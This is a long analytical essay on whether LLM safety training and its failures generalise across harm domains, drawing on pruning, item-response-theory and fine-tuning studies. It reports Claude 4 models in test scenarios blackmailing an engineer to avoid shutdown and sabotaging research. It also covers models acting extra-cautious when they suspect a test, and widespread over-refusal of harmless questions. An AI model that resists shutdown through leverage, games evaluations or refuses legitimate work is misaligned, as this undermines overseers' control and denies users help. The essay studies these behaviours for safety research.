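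The pruned copies learned to give bad advice in the training field about as well as unpruned ones, but they showed less misalignment elsewhere. The researchers counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it fell outside the training field, which avoids much of the leakage problem in earlier studies. In most cases, pruning weights identified from one field also reduced misalignment after training on another. Random pruning had no such effect.

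Pruning the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning aimed at emergent misalignment did. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that a model trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly malicious. The two kinds of spread therefore seem to depend on partly different weights. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the pruning aimed at emergent misalignment drew on up to 2.5 times as many candidate weights. But random pruning had no effect, so the number of weights alone can't explain the gap.

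The shared machinery may be limited to harmful advice. All three datasets have the same form and came from the same researchers. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code because it rarely causes emergent misalignment in general-purpose models from these families. Li and colleagues found that the internal directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, so intervening on weights identified from medical advice might do little to stop misalignment spreading from insecure code.

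### What shared weights predict

Pruning shows that harmful answers in several domains depend on some of the same weights, but this does not imply that damage in one domain will spread to the others. Refusal training mostly leaves a model's ability to write harmful answers in place, so an intervention can remove refusals on cybersecurity without changing the shared weights that produce those answers.

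Refusal also has shared machinery, which is more compact than the machinery behind harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal by pruning within five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model, whereas pruning within a stretch of up to a quarter of a model was not enough to disable harmful answers. Damage to refusal does not always affect every domain, even though the machinery is small and shared. Mistral lost most of its refusals on cybersecurity with almost no change on bias. Whether damage spreads must therefore depend on how an intervention changes the model, as well as on which parts the domains share.

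Knowing that different harms share weights is more useful for predicting the effects of interventions that act directly on those weights. Pruning weights for malware should also reduce hate speech, and the cross-domain matrix shows that it does. Such interventions should also have side effects on harmless subjects close to refused ones, as happened with financial advice.

The emergent-misalignment experiment is the only one of these that links particular weights to spread, because the researchers removed the weights before training the model on one field and measuring its behaviour in others. Researchers could use the same design for refusal by finding the weights that change most when a model unlearns refusal in physical safety, holding them fixed in a fresh copy and repeating the unlearning. If the model then stopped refusing physical safety requests but still refused cybersecurity ones,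 the fixed weights would help explain why the loss of refusal spreads.

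## Whether models that are unsafe in one domain are unsafe in others

Altering models takes substantial resources, so most experiments on spread cover only a few models and domains. Comparing existing models takes far fewer, because researchers have already run dozens of them through the same benchmarks. These comparisons show that a model that is less safe than its rivals in one domain is usually less safe in others too. On HarmBench, the correlation across models between most pairs of subjects is between 0.65 and 0.85. These correlations describe differences between models, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if somebody trained or damaged a single model in one domain.

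### How item response theory works

An ordinary benchmark score counts every question equally, although a question that every model passes does nothing to separate them. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates two properties of each question and a position for each model. A question's difficulty is the position at which a model has an even chance of passing, which on most safety benchmarks means giving a safe answer. Its discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. In the two-parameter version, a model at position *θ* passes a question with probability

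*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is the discrimination and *b* the difficulty. Take three invented questions and two models, one at −1 and the other at +1:

| Question | *a* | *b* | Model at −1 passes | Model at +1 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, average difficulty | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Blunt, average difficulty | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 62% |
| Sharp, hard | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 12% |

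The first question separates these two models best. The third would be more useful for comparing two very safe models.

A program estimates these values together by searching for the set that best explains which models passed which questions. The positions are relative, with zero roughly the average of the models in the study and +1 about one standard deviation safer.

A model can also have scores on several traits, with each question distinguishing between models on one or more of them. If a single trait predicts the answers in every domain, models differ mainly in how safe they are in general. If predicting the answers to chemistry questions requires a separate trait, some models are safer on chemistry than their answers in other domains would suggest, and others are less safe.

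### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The largest study of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), by two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers put 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks to as many as 192 chat models and estimated each model's position on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

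| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful), in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health questions) |

The clearest factor is refusal strictness, which follows the type of task. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test refusal across many subjects, and models' positions on the two correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models score higher on it by answering. So a model that looks safe in every domain does so partly because it readily refuses anything that looks suspicious, including harmless requests.

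None of the three factors corresponds to a subject, but the study could hardly have found one that did, because nearly all the benchmarks mix many subjects and the main analysis gave each model only one position per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a version of the analysis to the individual questions, but they summarised those results by benchmark too.

The third factor, "contextual harm", is doubtful. Its name is an odd fit for AdvBench, which consists of short, blunt requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that detect refusals by matching set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect this scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they can't tell from the data whether there are two factors or three, and that the factor names summarise statistical patterns and don't necessarily describe validated traits.

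### Subject or form of request

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* directly tests whether different subjects need separate traits, using the HarmBench answers of the 81 models in HELM Safety. HarmBench sorts its questions by form and by content. It has 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests (which come with a longer scenario) and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Its seven content categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, general harm and copyright.

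The researchers fitted one statistical model with a trait for each form and another with a trait for each content category. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the statistical model gave to what happened. Always giving a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a score of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of 77%. AIC and BIC measure how well each model fits the answers used for estimation, with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better on all three measures.

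| Grouping | Traits | Log-loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 25,806 | 32,961 |
| None, three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 17,600 | 28,001 |
| By form | 3 | 0.258 | 13,707 | 22,183 |
| By content | 7 | 0.255 | 13,961 | 25,080 |

Grouping by content predicts better by 0.003, half the standard deviation between splits. Grouping by form does better on AIC and BIC, and the researchers prefer it because it needs fewer traits. I would call the two tied on prediction alone, but form modestly better if simplicity counts.

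The advantage over a single trait is also smaller than it appears in the first row. A simpler one-trait version, in which every question discriminates equally, scored 0.330. Because it is a special case of the two-parameter version, the two-parameter version should fit the answers used for estimation at least as well. It fitted them far worse, probably because the program failed to find a good solution. The three-parameter version, which adds a minimum chance of passing each question, is the fairer comparison.

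The copyright questions also complicate the comparison, because the same 100 form a category in both groupings. This makes the groupings more alike and probably helps both of them beat a single trait. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends partly on whether it has memorised them. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, found that HarmBench's copyright questions had much less to do with safety than its other questions did. It also found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A model that looks unsafe on bias may therefore just be poor at reasoning.

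Without the copyright questions, separate traits for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than one trait, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The researchers did not repeat the test with the six remaining content categories, so it is unclear how much a question's subject matters when copyright is excluded.

The correlations between traits are more informative. Direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, and most pairs of subjects that don't include copyright correlate at between 0.65 and 0.85. If models' positions on these traits follow a normal distribution, about 27% of models are above average in one subject and below average in the other when the correlation is 0.65, and about 18% are when it is 0.85.

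A further test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models with similar overall scores, the two developers' pass rates still differed on 13 questions. When the researchers instead matched models by their scores within each form of request, the pass rates differed on only one question. When they matched by scores within each subject, the rates differed on two, both about cybercrime. The developers may therefore be strict about different things, which a single score would not show. Matching within a subject can also hide a real difference, since a developer that is stricter on all cybercrime questions will have higher cybercrime scores and so be matched with models that are equally strict.

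### From differences between models to changes within one

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, most of them at several temperature settings, on harmful prompts in 18 categories and ten languages. The main dimension along which the 61 resulting configurations differed was 7.4 times as large as the next. Zhang and colleagues infer that models refuse different harms mainly through "a shared mechanism", but a strong common factor does not by itself show that safety in different domains has a single cause inside each model.

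The statistical evidence is weaker than it would be from 61 independent models, because some of the 61 configurations are different settings of the same model. Sixteen were versions of Grok, with unsafe-response rates up to 28%, while no other family exceeded 12%. A few models that give unsafe responses across most domains can produce one dominant dimension almost by themselves. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was only 3.3.

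Even a perfect correlation between safety in different domains would not establish that they share a mechanism. Suppose three developers each train a model on refusals in chemistry and cybersecurity, the first using 100 in each subject, the second 1,000 and the third 10,000. Suppose also that refusals in one subject have no effect on the other. Safety in the two subjects will still rise together across the three models, because each developer put equal effort into both. If the third developer had left out cybersecurity, its model would be very safe on chemistry and unprotected on cyberattacks. The common factor does show that general strictness varies between developers and their models.

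Psychologists have the same problem with people. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* explains that faster people are often more accurate, yet a person who tries to respond faster becomes less accurate. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) argues that a trait estimated from many people's answers describes only where each person stands relative to the others, and need not exist inside any of them. The paper replies to Weinberger, who holds that a trait that causes test scores must do so within individuals. Even if Weinberger is right, a good statistical fit doesn't show that the trait is a cause.

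In experiments on single models, changing safety in one domain has sometimes changed it in another and sometimes not. Del Pinal and colleagues found that refusals about harassment also made a model much safer on chemical and biological requests, but when Mistral unlearned refusal on cybersecurity, its bias score barely changed. Either result could occur even if safety in the two domains correlates strongly across models.

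### What a short test can miss

Item response theory also makes testing cheaper. An adaptive test chooses each question according to the model's answers so far, picking the one with the most information at its estimated position:

*I* = *a*² *P*(1 − *P*)

In the earlier example, the sharp question of average difficulty has an information value of 1 for a model at 0, compared with 0.06 for the blunt one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage shrinks in longer tests. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

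A short test can reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models and still leave most domains untested. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reproduced AIR-Bench's ranking with a correlation of 0.91 using only six of its 5,694 questions. AIR-Bench has 314 categories of risk, so these six questions miss at least 308 of them. Random selection can also miss domains. Ten random HarmBench questions have about a 22% chance of including none on chemical and biological harm, and a 52% chance of including none on harassment.

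Averages also hide weak domains in full-length tests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested assistants on spoken requests, Muse Spark 1.2 had a comparatively low overall unsafe-response rate but responded unsafely disproportionately often on psychological harm. On SOSBench, GPT-4.1's unsafe-response rate was much higher in pharmacology than its average across domains.

An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues indicates that changing a model's behaviour in one domain has little effect on its estimated position. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, as a model might be if it recognised a safety test. When the instruction covered every HarmBench question, the estimated position typically rose by 1.69. When it covered only the model's weakest category, or only questions containing a trigger phrase, the position rose by between 0.24 and 0.35. Damage confined to one category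 would presumably lower the position by a similarly small amount.

A model's pattern of answers reveals more than its position. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones is unusual for a model's position, and a statistic that measures this detected 90% of the cases in which the extra caution covered one category, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. The check used 196 questions and worked about as well with 100 in the one version the researchers repeated, so it needs far more questions than a ten-question test provides. It can't detect a weakness that most models share. If nearly every model is poor on pharmacology, the pharmacology questions will count as difficult, and a model that fails them will look normal.

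## Which subjects safety training must cover

Comparing existing models cannot show whether refusals learned in one subject protect another, so the evidence has to come from experiments that control the training data. In these experiments, models usually became safer even in subjects with few or no training examples, but the effect was weaker there, and the largest improvement came mostly from refusing nearly everything. Developers therefore need training examples from every domain where a failure would be serious, along with harmless questions from the same domains. Teaching a model the reasons for its rules seems to make safe behaviour generalise more widely than examples alone, though the best evidence for this concerns behaviour other than answering hazardous questions.

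### Training on one domain at a time

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence that stops a model that has begun to produce harmful text by disrupting its internal representations. The researchers split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and tested the models across categories under six attacks. Protection was strong in the category a model was trained on. Training on a broad category, "harmful and illegal activities", gave better protection in other categories than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

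Mushtaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in reverse. Unlearning refusals for varied physical-safety questions did much wider damage than unlearning refusals for cybersecurity questions. Variety in the training set may therefore help both protection and damage spread. However, a category as broad as illegal activities probably includes some cybercrime and fraud, so part of the apparent spread is probably ordinary transfer within a domain.

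Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment illustrates how much less safe a model is in a domain that its safety training omits. Compared with training on all categories, training on harassment examples alone produced about 60% of the improvement on chemical and biological requests and left an unsafe-response rate five times as high.

Both experiments trained on only one category. A developer is more likely to cover a dozen domains and overlook one, and training on the dozen would probably protect the missing domain better than training on any single one. A direct test would leave out each domain in turn, keep the total number of examples constant, and compare the result with a model trained on every domain. Testing the models on harmless questions from the omitted domain as well would show whether any protection was more than general caution.

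*HyperSafe* (2026) left out whole categories of data, but these were categories of ordinary tasks rather than of harm. Its system for restoring safety to fine-tuned models normally learns from 18 task domains. Removing dialogue, mathematics and code, or reading questions left the rate of harmful answers at 0.15% or below, while removing instruction-following tasks raised it from 0.05% to 4.88%. That was also the largest cut, at six of the 18 domains, so the amount of data removed may explain some of the difference. Even so, it would have been hard to predict which removal would matter most without testing them.

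Safety training must also cover the different forms a request can take. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained image-reading models to refuse harmful requests of one form, either questions about an image or instructions to locate something in it. Models trained only on questions refused harmful location requests about as often as before. Training only on location requests increased refusals of both forms, but the model then declined 55.0% of harmless questions on one test.

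How far training transfers also depends on the model. *The Missing Half* (2026) found that fine-tuning on refusals greatly reduced a different kind of risky behaviour, which arises during training itself, in two Qwen3 models but barely changed it in Llama-3.1-8B. Developers therefore can't safely assume that transfer measured in one model will hold in another.

### Preference training with uneven coverage

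Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, studied domains that the training data covers thinly. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which every training example pairs a request with a safe answer and an unsafe one. Let *p* be the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *p*₀ the probability under a reference model, usually the version from before training. For each pair,

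*m* = log[*p*(safe) / *p*₀(safe)] − log[*p*(unsafe) / *p*₀(unsafe)]

*L* = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−*βm*))]

Training reduces *L* by making the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to the reference model. At the start, *m* is 0 and *L* is 0.69. With *β* at 0.1, as in this study, doubling the probability of the safe answer and halving that of the unsafe one lowers *L* to 0.63. The better the model already separates a pair, the less that pair influences training.

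The pairs came from two public collections whose labels were poor indicators of safety. In one, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the safer of two answers. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because the labels mostly reflected helpfulness. After filtering, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained. A model can therefore train on many questions about a subject and still learn very little about refusing them.

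Kumar and colleagues started from three models without working refusals (versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and compared five ways of training on the same pairs. Four of them take account of difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. These are the average unsafe-response rates over the three models and three benchmarks (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI), recalculated from the published results:

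| Method | How it uses the pairs | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 84.9% |
| Standard DPO | Random order | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed order, easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages of rising difficulty, with a new reference model at each | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a growing pool that starts with the easiest pairs | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | A growing pool within each of three stages, with a new reference model at each | 9.9% |

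Staged-Competence, the researchers' own method, cut the rate by 13.6 points compared with standard DPO, without any extra pairs. Reordering, the only change in the sequential method, accounts for about 4 of those points. Staged-Competence's growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair, since easy pairs are available from the beginning, and replacing the reference model lets training move the model further from its starting point. The result still shows that the number of examples in a domain doesn't determine how safe a model becomes there.

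To examine coverage, Kumar and colleagues used a language model to sort the training and test prompts into categories of harm. The categories that each contained less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

| Category | Share of training | Share of test | Unsafe, standard DPO | Unsafe, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
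| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Professional advice without qualifications | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
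| All other categories | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Both training methods used the same roughly 150 malware examples, so the fall from 24.2% to 3.8% for malware is not evidence that a model trained without such examples would refuse. The experiment never withheld a domain, and even the rarest category had about 65 pairs.

The paper emphasises that the model improved most in rare categories, where training coverage was thinnest. They improved more than common categories in percentage points (22.2 against 12.1), but almost equally in proportion (75% against 73%). The new method therefore made both groups safer, but the relative gap between them changed little. Rare categories were 1.8 times as unsafe as common ones under standard DPO and 1.7 times under the new method.

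Thin coverage can't fully explain that disadvantage either. The models gave no unsafe answers about child sexual abuse, the category with the fewest examples, while illegal activity made up a quarter of the training data and had a 21.6% rate of unsafe answers under standard DPO. The paper doesn't report each category's rate before training, so it's unclear how far each one had to improve.

The absolute rates of unsafe answers are probably too low. People checked 200 of the judge's labels and found 13 unsafe answers among the 100 labelled safe, but only one safe answer among the 100 labelled unsafe. Over-refusal does not seem to explain the gains, since the new method's models refused at most 1.1% of XSTest's harmless questions on average.

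A larger dataset did not improve coverage. After standard DPO on a second collection of 45,175 pairs, about four times as many, Llama gave unsafe answers 72.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the smaller, cleaner set. Kumar and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the worse result. The larger set also had only 4,617 distinct prompts, so much of its extra size came from repeated prompts.

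### Refusing a whole topic

Safety training on a subject can also make a model refuse harmless questions about it. Another 2026 paper titled *Safety for Whom?* (by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, and unrelated to the study of spoken requests) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. One test pair consists of a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a request to argue that the force's conduct was malicious.

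The second request is ordinary political advocacy, and few people would call it hazardous. The researchers say the boundary is up to whoever deploys the model, such as a school that wants a neutral civics tutor. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn a boundary within a subject, wherever someone chooses to set it.

To build the training data, the researchers instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt, and a second model checked whether it had. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) produced no usable refusal, and the usual procedure would silently drop them. These are plausibly the prompts on which the model most needs training. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut the loss to 79 prompts (0.20%). The alternative was to attach a generic refusal taken from another prompt. The researchers claim only that each repair kept the difficult prompts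 in the data, not that it improved the trained model.

Training on the political refusals alone appeared to protect every other domain as well. After four passes through the data, refusal of the targeted political prompts had risen from 9.47% to 84.75%, and the average unsafe-response rate on three general benchmarks had fallen from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model now declined 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2%. Adding harmless examples to the training data removed most of the over-refusal and most of the protection with it. The trained models in this table each made 12 passes, and their figures average two runs:

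| Training | Unsafe, general benchmarks | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Harmless political questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 2.0% | – |
| Political refusals only | 0.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| With general harmless examples | 20.6% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| With general harmless examples and political boundary examples | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The rows also differ slightly in how the researchers generated the refusals and harmless answers, but the main difference is far too large to be explained by that. Once the model stopped refusing indiscriminately, political training had lowered the unsafe-response rate elsewhere by only about 6 or 7 points. *Safety for Whom?* cites ThinkSafe, a similar method that trained the same model on harmful prompts from many subjects. The model trained with ThinkSafe had an average unsafe-response rate of 5.6% on the same three benchmarks, with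 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The two studies may have used different subsets of questions, but the comparison strongly favours broad coverage.

Over-refusal also needs its own test in each domain, as the table shows. The model trained with general harmless examples had an over-refusal rate of 3.0% on XSTest, yet it refused almost a third of harmless political questions. Boundary examples, which are harmless questions closely matched to the harmful ones, largely solved this. In a comparison where adding them was the only change, they cut refusal of harmless political questions from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the matching harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. They also reduced over-refusal in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although it still refused 28.7% of the harmless questions.

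Replacing harmless answers from an outside source with the model's own lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, but slightly reduced safety. The researchers also built a dataset on religion but did not test it, so the remedies have worked on only one subject so far.

Under OpenAI's newer policy, a model may answer a question on a hazardous subject as long as the answer would not materially help someone do harm. For example, it may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods but no working instructions. Yuan and colleagues consider a rule such as "never answer virology requests" too conservative. They compared the newer approach with refusal training based on apparent intent, using prompts from ChatGPT users and models with the same architecture and amount of safety training. The newer approach was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe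 on plainly malicious ones. It still relies on a written policy for each category, so someone has to identify the category first.

### Training on reasons

The main argument for teaching principles is that no developer can list every dangerous request in advance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the models worked as agents with tools, they sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers mainly blame the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Covering more subjects in the same format would not have filled that gap.

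They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
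| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test helped surprisingly little until the answers also explained the behaviour. Training on advice about dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the test, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training close to the test improved the test score without reducing misalignment on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received that kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on a test can therefore make the test less useful for detecting misalignment without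 fixing the misalignment.

It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. To produce the answers with reasons, the researchers instructed the model to be transparent, follow rules and defer to people. Those instructions may have changed what the model did as well as how it explained itself. The advice data also depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misaligned behaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice, the reasons or both.

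Making the training prompts more varied had a separate benefit. The researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to existing harmful chat requests. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the requests themselves stayed the same. This is an easy way to extend coverage to new forms without writing questions on new subjects.

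Other work supports this. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a study from outside Anthropic, found that adding refusals to a model's early training made it harder to attack after later fine-tuning. The greatest improvement came when the researchers then added material on moral education, though its benefit may depend on the refusals already being there. Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack than training on everything, probably because it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material.

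For hazardous queries, I would put broad coverage first. Kutasov and colleagues measured how a model behaves when it faces a dilemma of its own, and a model can hold good principles without noticing that a neutral-sounding chemistry question is dangerous. It also can't work out from principles what political content a particular school or company wants to allow. Examples supply such details. Reasons are most valuable for requests that nobody anticipated, and developers can write them into the examples, so reasons and coverage don't compete much for resources. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that combining principles with demonstrations worked best.

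A developer could test how far the principles generalise by leaving one domain's examples out of safety training during development, measuring the model's safety in that domain, and then adding the examples before release. Repeating this with different domains would be the missing experiment described above.

### How many questions each domain needs

A model can have a low overall failure rate and still be very unsafe in one domain. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them about pharmacology, and a model fails on 20 of the 50 and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but its failure rate in pharmacology is 40%. In general, if a domain makes up a share *w* of the questions and the overall failure rate is *F*, the failure rate in that domain can be as high as *F*/*w*.

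Real differences between domains can be large. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe-response rates under ordinary prompting ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, the range narrowed to 14.78%–22.66%. The rate for violent crimes rose by about 15 points, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly. The domain that looks safest in ordinary use may therefore show the largest rise in unsafe responses under attack, so a test needs to report both conditions.

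Giving each domain the same number of questions removes the problem of weighting. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) did this because earlier collections had favoured subjects such as fraud, with self-harm nearly three times less represented. But its ten questions per category are too few to judge any one category. If a model's true failure rate is *u*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent questions is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the failure rate:

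*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Questions in the domain, with no failures | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A perfect score on 50 questions is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. With ten questions per category, a model with a true failure rate of 5% in all 44 categories would still get a perfect score in about 26 of them.

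These bounds are optimistic. They assume that the questions are a random sample of the domain, but many benchmarks contain near-copies from a few templates, which provide less information than the same number of independent questions. They also assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses one unsafe answer in ten, the bound for 50 questions rises from 5.8% to about 6.5%. The 95% confidence applies to each domain separately, so to be 95% sure that the same bound holds in all of 20 domains, a developer would need about 100 questions per domain instead of 50.

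Few developers have the resources to write and check 300 questions in every domain, and they don't need that many everywhere. About 60 questions without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%, which may be acceptable for misleading health advice. For weapons, where a single useful answer could do great harm, even 1% may be too high. It makes sense to set the number of questions by the severity of the harm, and to add more wherever the first batch produces a failure. Each domain also needs a matching set of harmless questions, because the political experiment showed that a general test can miss over-refusal in a particular subject.

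For each domain, the published results should give the number of questions, the number of failures, the upper bound and the refusal rate on harmless questions. An average can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them. Developers could also publish the number of training examples in each domain, as Kumar and colleagues did, so that outsiders know where to look for weaknesses.

After any later change, a model should be retested in all domains, including those the change did not concern. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured many fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B and found that the size and direction of the shift in safety varied by category and model. On copyright, both models became safer on average. The researchers conclude that each fine-tuned model needs to be tested separately in each category.

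Detecting a change takes more questions than detecting a failure. Larsen's figures implied that, for one small model, at most about 15% of answers change label between two runs by chance. At 15%, the net change has a margin of error of about 7.6 points with 100 questions and 3.8 points with 400. A retest with 50 questions per domain would detect a drop as large as Mistral's 57-point loss of refusals on bias, but could easily miss a ten-point decline.
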